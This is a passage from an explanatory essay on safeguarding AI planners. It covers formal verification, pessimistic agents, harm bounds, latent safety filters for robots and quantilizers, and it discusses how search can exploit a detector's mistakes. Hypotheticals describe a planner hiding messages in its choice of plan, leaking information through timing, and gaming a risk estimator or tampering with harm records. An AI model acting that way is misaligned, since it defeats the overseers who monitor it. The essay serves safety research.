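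The specification has to be right as well. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, because of Goodhart's law, it may need to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning. One attempt to write such a specification defines harm in terms of violated boundaries. They also require that a plan can satisfy the specification completely, so that the planner gains nothing by exceeding it. A car that provably stops before the wall earns no extra credit for stopping 10 m earlier. This relieves the optimization pressure on the specification, but the planner still maximises a task score, and the highest-scoring plan may involve something the specification leaves out.

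### Can anyone show that the model covers the world?

The main objection is that no one can prove that a model matches the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that in the near term no one will get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world.

Dickson's main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to verify that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

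He thinks the dangers people worry about most are even harder to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, one would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

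The software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and examining each threat directly.

Moving the problem can still be useful if the new version is easier to check. In the car's model, a step is between 1.0 and 1.2 m, so an engineer can ask whether that is true on ice. A learned classifier can't be questioned this way because its assumptions are spread across millions of numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

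They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because an AI can carry out one plan using a model that is accurate only along that plan's path, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful effect of every plan it might approve, in a form that people can trust.

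### Precision and soundness

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answers several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her most important reply is that a model can be sound without being precise. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if no one knows what the temperature will be. Likewise, a verifier could screen a virus without predicting how ill it would make someone. It could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any combination might let it enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rejects some safe cases along with the dangerous ones.

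That is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, although the proof's biological assumptions would still have to be correct. The proof would also cover only what the specification mentions, so a virus proven unable to enter human cells might still destroy the world's wheat.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests an easier target in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A board of experts would list safe DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. The proof would then concern a machine that people designed, and the board would make the biological judgments. Such a proof is much more plausible, but the machine is only as safe as the list, and researchers would have to wait for the board's approval before making anything new.

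Ammann also limits the framework to areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't quickly grow into large ones. Power grids and supply chains are good candidates, but chatbots aren't because natural language is too open-ended. She expects that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that verified infrastructure would make it harder for people or AI systems to cause widespread damage.

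Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He calls the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible", and says he would love to see a demonstration project that might prove him wrong. His complaint about the mismatch is fair. A verified power grid would be valuable, but it wouldn't provide a catastrophe detector for a planner that can also trade shares, write to people and order chemicals.

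### Guarantees with a probability

Critics sometimes treat a guarantee as a claim of perfect safety. Ammann points out that a proof can also establish an upper limit, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and a plan is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

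$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A guarantee of 99.9% over 1,000 steps requires $\varepsilon$ to be about one in a million.

The formula is reliable only if the value of $\varepsilon$ holds for the steps the planner will choose. Engineers who measured $\varepsilon$ on ordinary roads would underestimate it for a planner that prefers icy shortcuts. Measuring a detector's accuracy on typical plans has the same problem.

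Sound verification also leaves the planner free to choose among the plans that pass. A planner that picks one of a million acceptable plans could hide a message of up to about 20 bits in its choice. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader notes that the AI might still leak information through the time or energy it uses. Few practical planning problems have a single acceptable answer, so Ammann offers a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

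### Stopping when a prediction fails

If the model might be wrong, engineers can monitor the system and intervene when events don't match the model's predictions. Switching the system off may be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

Ammann describes one design of this kind, in which an advanced controller does the work and a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier checks that the cautious controller could recover from any state the system might reach in the next couple of steps. If the system might reach a state it couldn't recover from, the cautious controller takes over at once. Proving safety over a few steps is much easier than proving that the advanced controller is safe forever, as the car's widening range shows.

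The car also shows how a monitor can fail. Suppose the car starts at exactly zero on ice, and every later sensor reading is exact, though the sensor is guaranteed to be accurate only to within 0.5 m. After two steps, the car is at 3.0 m, while the model allows 2.9 m at most. But a reading of 3.0 m could mean that the car is at 2.5 m, so the monitor raises no alarm. The third step takes the car to 4.5 m, where it hits the wall.

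With a sensor accurate to 0.05 m, the monitor would detect the mismatch after the first step, because the car would be at 1.5 m and the model allowed no more than 1.25 m. The car would still have 3 m to stop, but it might not be able to. The backup relies on a prediction about braking, and if that prediction is also based on a dry road, the same mistake affects both controllers.

Monitoring therefore works best against errors that show up early and leave time to recover. It does little against an effect that the model omits and the sensors don't measure, because every reading may match the model's prediction until the harm is done.

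Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor tests whether the condition still holds. He is right, though, that the word "guaranteed" can hide how much depends on that condition.

Dickson argues that someone who receives a proof about a machine also has to know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. He expects this to require intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These would reduce the need for inspection, but people would then have to trust the hardware.

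### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a verified gatekeeper.

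The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the work. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for those plans into tools for writing and checking formal models.

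It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser.

Ammann set out the programme's current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, conceding that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems.

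ARIA attributes its move towards software to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and hasn't said that physical models proved impossible. The move is therefore not clearly a victory for the critics, who already accepted that proofs work for software. But the programme will now probably provide less evidence on the disputed question of whether anyone can build useful, sound models of complicated physical and social systems.

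Formal verification has a good record in software. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The obstacle has been the work of proving, which has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI could reduce that work. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that writing the models and specifications would remain the bottleneck.

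Ammann partly agrees with him. She expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, so the programme is also funding tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify security-critical components and one for adversarial evaluation.

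## Does it help to treat unfamiliar plans as dangerous?

Rejecting unfamiliar plans helps if the planner can identify them. In robot experiments, safety filters that rejected unfamiliar actions prevented more failures than ordinary filters but left more tasks unfinished. The general approach, conservatism, treats plans as unsafe unless they are familiar or are safe under every plausible model.

Conservatism is attractive because it lets designers reject a strange plan without knowing what is wrong with it. A formal proof doesn't have this advantage, since it covers only the effects in its world model.

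### Three kinds of caution

The simplest way to treat unfamiliar plans as dangerous is to permit only plans from a known list. A cook who uses only the ingredients in a recipe book won't serve anyone methanol, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

A learned category can replace the list. An ordinary classifier trained on safe and poisonous drinks can put its boundary anywhere between the two groups, so an unusual drink may fall on either side. A conservative concept's boundary fits as tightly as possible around the safe examples, so most unusual drinks fall outside it. The result still depends on the abstraction used to describe the drinks, because one that doesn't distinguish methanol from ethanol puts both inside the category.

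Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a strict version of avoiding unfamiliar plans, in which an agent watches a mentor and takes only actions the mentor has taken in the same state. They think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state rarely recurs, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. The agent therefore needs a measure of which situations are similar enough, and a planner can search for plans that this measure wrongly counts as similar.

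Another approach is to reject plans on which several models disagree. Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind, called an ensemble penalty, on their Wall task. The models learn from the same data but start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

A planner can also keep every model that fits the evidence reasonably well and judge each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. This resembles the over-approximation in a formal proof, except that no one has shown that the models cover everything that could happen.

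Judging a plan by the most pessimistic model's prediction can give a different verdict from rejecting plans the models disagree about. If three models all predict a 30% chance of a crash, they agree, but that risk is high enough to reject the plan. If they disagree only about which of two safe parking spaces the car will end up in, a test for disagreement may reject the plan although every model rates it safe.

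### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that always assumes the worst plausible model:

1. The agent starts with a set of world models and gives each a prior, which is its probability before any evidence. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observes the world.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the probability, such as 95%.
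3. It picks the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of those models.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the selected models and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, the agent follows

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it can ask a mentor to choose an action instead. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers know is safe. The agent tends to ask when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case, and it always asks when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

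The main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event $E$ that has never happened in its experience. Nobody has to define $E$ or be able to recognise it, but it must be simple enough for the agent's class of models to represent.

The proof uses a copy of the true world model, changed only so that all rewards stop forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor the true model over the copy. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays among the selected models, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers some other action or asks the mentor.

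Let $w$ be the prior of the true model and $c$ the copy's prior as a fraction of $w$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ first is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

With $w$ at 1 in 100 and $c$ at 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires the selected models to hold all but one ten-millionth of the probability. Cohen and Hutter point out that demonstrations by the mentor can raise $w$ before the agent starts. These demonstrations can't raise $c$, because they fit the copy just as well as the true model.

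This result holds at any optimization pressure because the agent already searches over every possible policy. It also requires less of people than checking plans does because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a mentor might fail to recognise a long series of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident.

The theorem also applies to good events. The first cure for a disease is unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough for the theorem to cover that event would probably leave it to the mentor. The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing more wisely among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

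No one can build this agent for a complex world, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen and Hutter offer it as a model for practical approximations.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Similar reasoning can support a detector that is separate from the planner. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A detector could block any action whose limit is too high.

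They compare the problem to consulting a committee. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. But if the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method ignores those with very little support. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory only if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

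$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

Say four theories assess the same action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 0.1% |
| D | 1% | 50% |

The method drops D when $\alpha$ is 5%, which gives a limit of 0.2%, but keeps it when $\alpha$ is 0.5%, which raises the limit to 50%. The weighted average of all four predictions is about 0.6%. So the result can depend almost entirely on whether the method keeps one unlikely theory. If the true theory had a prior of 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below 1 in 100,000, so the method would have to keep theories far less likely than D.

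Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 turns. A player who receives a reward above a set limit triggers an explosion, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. They chose this design to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the detector rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler detector that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The detector's 1,024 theories always included the true one, so the experiment shows how caution reduces reward but doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing.

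The method can also protect against some attempts to cheat the detector. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, while another might predict whether the records show harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so past data can't distinguish them. A cautious detector keeps both. If the theory about actual harm classifies tampering with the records as harm, the detector can block the first attempt to tamper.

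But a practical version would use a neural network to estimate the bound, and the network would make mistakes. The agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in this risk estimator, which is the same problem as a planner searching against a detector. Bengio and colleagues list ruling this out as an open problem.

### The truth has to be among the models

Both results assume that the true model is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set that includes every world model a computer program could approximate. This makes the assumption fairly safe, but no one can calculate with such a set.

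A practical system has to use a smaller set of models, perhaps a few neural networks of the same design. Even the most pessimistic of them may be too optimistic, for example if every model of how a car drives leaves out ice.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the evidence eventually favours the theories closest to the truth. But closeness here means closeness on the kind of data the system has seen, so the closest theory can still be badly wrong about a plan nobody has tried.

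A weaker condition would be enough to prevent missed catastrophes. For every catastrophic plan, at least one of the models the system keeps must predict the catastrophe, even if that model is wrong about many other things. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a system reasons with partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. This would be easier than finding one correct model of everything, but someone would still have to show that the partial explanations cover the plans a strong search might find.

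### Filters that detect the point of no return

Engineers have built working versions of these ideas for robots. A latent safety filter checks a robot's actions using the compressed states of a learned world model, which researchers call latent states. The version by Nakamura and colleagues has two parts. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative if latent state $z$ is already a failure. A value $V(z)$ is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure, whatever it does next:

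$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state the world model predicts after action $a$.

For example, let $\ell$ be a car's distance from a wall in metres. The car is moving at 3 m per step and can slow by 1 m per step with each step, so it needs another 3 m to stop (2 m, then 1 m). If the wall is 5 m away, the car can stop with 2 m to spare, so $V = 2$. If the wall is 2 m away, the car hasn't hit it yet ($\ell = 2$), but even the hardest braking takes the car 1 m too far, so $V = -1$.

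In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed run, the value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected failure at step 28, when they had fallen. In 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

The filter learns its values entirely inside the world model, so gaps in the model's training data affect them. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on data from a simulated car that never turned right. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. The missing data made this filter too cautious, but it can also make a filter too optimistic.

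### The car that jumped out of danger

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that had to avoid a circular zone and a rectangular one. The training data never showed the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. A filter that relies on this prediction would not stop the car.

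The failure classifier may be working correctly here, because the predicted state is safe. Generative models often produce familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar inputs, so checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help much either. Seo and colleagues measured this in a setting where the car had never entered the danger zone during training. A filter that checked only the familiarity of the state recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% for one that checked the state and action together.

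Their own filter, UNISafe, recognised 95%. It trains several models to predict the next latent state and measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, separately from chance in the world itself. If $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the models' predictions and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is, the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k).$$

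If two models predict which way a block will fall and both give left and right equal chances, their combined prediction is no more spread out than either model's own, so $u$ is zero. More data might not help, because the fall may be random. If instead one model is sure of left and the other is sure of right, the combined prediction is still 50–50, but neither model's own prediction has any spread, so all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

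UNISafe treats any step with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure by replacing the classifier's output with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and a multiple of $\epsilon - u$. The value $V$ then becomes negative when the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an unfamiliar situation, and the filter can steer the robot away before that point.

The researchers set the threshold using familiar runs that they had kept out of training. This gives a statistical guarantee that the filter will seldom mistake familiar behaviour for unfamiliar, but not that it will catch unfamiliar behaviour, because they had no examples of that to calibrate with. The filter's accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share only to 96% and cut the share of safe states the filter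 accepted from 93% to 85%.

### What caution achieved in block plucking

Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a harder simulated task. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
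| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Filter that learned only from successes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain filter and slightly more successes, but unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. This is good evidence that caution about unfamiliar actions can prevent failures without making a robot useless.

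The filter that learned only from successes is close to a conservative concept, because it treats everything unlike a success as dangerous. It did only slightly better than the plain filter. UNISafe also learned from labelled failures, which suggests that checking for familiarity works better alongside a failure classifier than in place of one. Two other methods trained the filter to give cautious estimates without measuring uncertainty, and they failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

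The cruder measure didn't separate disagreement between models from randomness in the world. Its failure rate was two percentage points lower than UNISafe's, a difference small enough to be luck, but it left 28% of runs unfinished because it stopped the robot for uncertainty that had little to do with danger.

### When the models agree on a mistake

Disagreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this with a simulated car and a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the patch than outside it, and it stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

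All the models had learned from the same 1,500 drives, none of which included a slippery patch. The car's position and steering probably resembled what was in those drives, so the models all made the same wrong prediction about where it would go next. Another filter, which checked whether its own safety estimates were consistent over time, also failed because the estimates all came from the same faulty model and therefore agreed with one another.

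Disagreement between models can also fail to reveal errors in long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a common type of world model that predicts many steps ahead without new observations. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about individual steps, but it did not reliably reflect the error that built up over a long prediction. The predictions tended to drift towards situations that were common in the training data, where the models agreed again, so the estimated uncertainty fell even as the prediction moved further from reality. A planner that considers long plans could therefore receive its lowest uncertainty scores for some of its least accurate predictions.

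*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a case where disagreement within the ensemble gave no useful warning. In a simulated driving task, the world model's predictions lost track of obstacles, and the car avoided none of them unless the researchers supplied their positions directly. This disagreement scored 0.52 as a test for obstacles, where 0.5 is chance.

Models can also share a bias towards harmless outcomes. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested world models that predict video and found that they often understate or leave out the severe consequences of hazardous actions. If every model in an ensemble leaves out the same injury, the plan will look safe whether a planner checks how much the models disagree or uses their worst prediction.

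Search makes such errors more important because it can select plans with mistakenly low uncertainty scores, just as it can with risk scores. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar. Their experiments measured how well the filter restrained a fixed robot policy, not a planner that searched for actions the filter would wrongly accept.

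### Caution that follows observed errors

Cao and Bansal's remedy is to measure how wrong the world model has recently been. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the state it infers from the latest observation, $z_t$. The error is the distance between them:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|.$$

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ and considers every latent state within that distance of the next prediction. It then acts on the lowest safety value it finds there:

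$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

The radius grows with the prediction errors, so when predictions are accurate it can be small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the main simulation, the target is a radius that covers 80% of errors. An error outside the radius raises the target to 84% for the next step, and an error inside lowers it to 79%. Over time these changes balance when about one error in five falls outside.

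The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius widened, the safety value fell, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters' rates. They then disturbed the model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. Their filter now had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, which stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than it had without the disturbances.

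The researchers tested the filters on a real robot that threw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded failures to see how many each filter could prevent. When the camera images were two thirds of a second old, the best rival filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Each condition had only 20 recorded failures, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Too late for the first mistake

This filter, like a monitor on a formally verified system, helps only if an error shows up early enough to recover. The car had time to turn because the slippery patch began some distance before the obstacle. If the patch had begun right beside the obstacle, the crash might have been the first large error.

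Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It starts with the widest radius it allows, which gives some protection before it has collected data. But the researchers set that maximum using errors from earlier runs, so it may be too small for a new kind of error. The radius can also shrink over a long period of accurate predictions, so the filter may be least cautious just before something changes.

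They do prove a limit on how often errors exceed the radius. With the settings from the vase task, there is at least a 95% chance that such errors occur in no more than 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, provided the run resembles the calibration runs. For 1,000 steps, the limit is about 32%. These limits are averages over time, so the filter could still be wrong at a critical step.

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the possibility that an unprecedented event will be terrible before it has made an error or seen any evidence for it. This is why its guarantee covers the first mistake, and also why it avoids many things that would have been harmless.

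### The price in lost usefulness

When a filter can't distinguish danger from novelty, making it more cautious also prevents safe successes. Nakamura and colleagues tested a rival filter on the green-block task at two thresholds. The stricter threshold cut failures from 28% to 22%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 70% and safe successes fell from 68% to 8%.

In the block-plucking results, such a trade is not worthwhile however bad a failure is, because either UNISafe or leaving the robot switched off is always better. Suppose an unfinished run has a penalty of 1, a failure has a penalty of $c$ and a success has none. The average penalty per run is then $0.20c + 0.08$ for UNISafe and $0.18c + 0.28$ for the version with the cruder measure. The cruder version's penalty is lower than UNISafe's only if $c$ is more than 10. But leaving the robot switched off has a penalty of 1, which is lower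 than either version's once $c$ exceeds 4.6.

A catastrophe is much more than 4.6 times as bad as an unfinished task. If it were 1,000 times as bad, a filter that left 8% of runs unfinished would have to fail less than about once in 1,100 runs to be better than doing nothing. This comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true. UNISafe failed in one run in five. Some of that is due to the robot's own policy, which failed in 41% of runs without the filter, but it shows how far these prototypes are from the reliability a catastrophe detector needs.

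False alarms can also make a planner's choice more dangerous. In the million-plan example, catching 90% of the missed catastrophes cut the chance of choosing one from 92% to about 30%. If a test for unfamiliarity catches as many but also rejects a random 90% of the safe plans, the chance falls only to about 58%, because the best remaining safe plan is usually worse, so a missed catastrophe can more easily beat it. The test has to reject dangerous plans at a higher rate than good ones, but a good plan that nobody has tried may look just as strange as a dangerous one.

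Rejecting unfamiliar plans is most limiting for planners that people use to find something new. A delivery robot can do nearly all its work with familiar actions, so rejecting the rest barely limits it. But a planner that designs medicines is useful because it proposes molecules that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce unnecessary caution. For a new medicine, though, someone would first have to establish that the molecule is safe to try.

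## Does it help to search less hard, or differently?

A planner that searches less hard is less likely to find the detector's mistakes. In what researchers call mild optimization, the planner deliberately limits its search and chooses a good enough plan instead of the best one found. Designers can use this to limit the risk without knowing which catastrophes the detector misses, but they give up some task performance, and how well the limit works depends on the source of ordinary plans.

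### Settling for good enough

The simplest way to search less hard is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above a set level. In the million-plan example, 100 of the 900,100 passing plans are missed catastrophes, and these score 3 points higher on average than the other passing plans. About 20,500 plans score above 2, including 84 missed catastrophes, so a plan chosen at random from this group has a 0.4% chance of being a catastrophe. Only two or three plans score above 5, and on average nine in ten of those are missed catastrophes.

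A satisficer therefore needs a modest target score and a rule for choosing among the plans that reach it. The highest-scoring plan is always one of those plans, so a planner that only requires a score above 2 may return the same plan a maximiser would pick. That plan is a missed catastrophe 92% of the time.

### Drawing from the top fraction

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise method called a quantilizer. It works as follows:

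1. Start with a base distribution, a source of ordinary plans such as those people would propose.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Keep the top fraction $q$, for example the top 1%.
4. Draw one of those plans at random, in proportion to how likely each was under the base distribution.

With $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a planner that always picks the best plan.

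MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness first. A maximiser with a badly specified goal might choose that, but hardly any person would propose it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to draw it.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely:

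$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that plan $a$ would do, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%. This bound holds however wrong the scores are, because the proof doesn't use them.

### The million-plan example again

Suppose the base distribution is a random draw from the 900,100 plans that pass the detector. A missed catastrophe then has a probability of 1 in 9,001 under the base, and the quantilizer does as follows:

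| Top fraction $q$ | Plans it draws from | Average task score | Upper limit on risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,100 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 90,010 | 1.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 9,001 | 2.7 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 3.4 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 4.1 | none | 24% |
| Best plan only | 1 | 5.5 | none | 92% |

Drawing from the top 1% gets more than half the score of the best safe plan (about 4.8), with a risk under 1%.

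The quantilizer's risk at a given $q$ doesn't grow with the number of candidates. With ten million candidates in the same proportions as in the table, its risk at $q = 0.01$ would still be 0.8%, while the maximiser's would rise above 92%. The upper limit on the quantilizer's risk also doesn't depend on the catastrophes' head start of 3 points, which designers would struggle to measure. Even if every missed catastrophe outscored every safe plan, only 100 of the top 9,001 plans would be catastrophes, so the quantilizer's risk would be 1.1%, while a maximiser would be certain to choose a catastrophe.

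Quantilizing is a way of searching less, and a planner can get a similar guarantee by drawing fewer candidates. If it draws $n$ plans from the base distribution and picks the best, the chance that at least one of them is a missed catastrophe is at most $n$ times the base rate, and so is the chance of picking one.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on how much likelier any plan may become achieves a higher expected score.

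### Where the bound stops helping

The bound multiplies whatever risk the base distribution already has. If one in 100 ordinary plans were catastrophes that the detector missed, and those plans scored best, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose a catastrophe every time. Designers therefore need some reason, independent of the detector, to think that catastrophes are rare in the base distribution, such as a long record of people acting on similar plans.

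Even people's plans may have a large expected harm. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If an everyday decision has a tiny chance of setting off an enormous disaster, the average harm of the base distribution may already be large, and capping a quantilizer's expected harm at a hundred times that average would not make it safe.

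The risk also accumulates over repeated draws. At 0.8% per plan, a quantilizer that chooses 100 plans independently has a 57% chance of choosing at least one missed catastrophe. Drawing 100 plans from the base distribution would carry about a 1.1% chance of the same outcome.

Long plans can make this much worse. If a planner quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, with $q = 0.1$, each step can become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. Every step may look like something a person would do, even though nobody would do all ten in a row. Designers can avoid this by drawing whole plans from the base distribution and quantilizing once, but then they need a good model of how people make whole plans.

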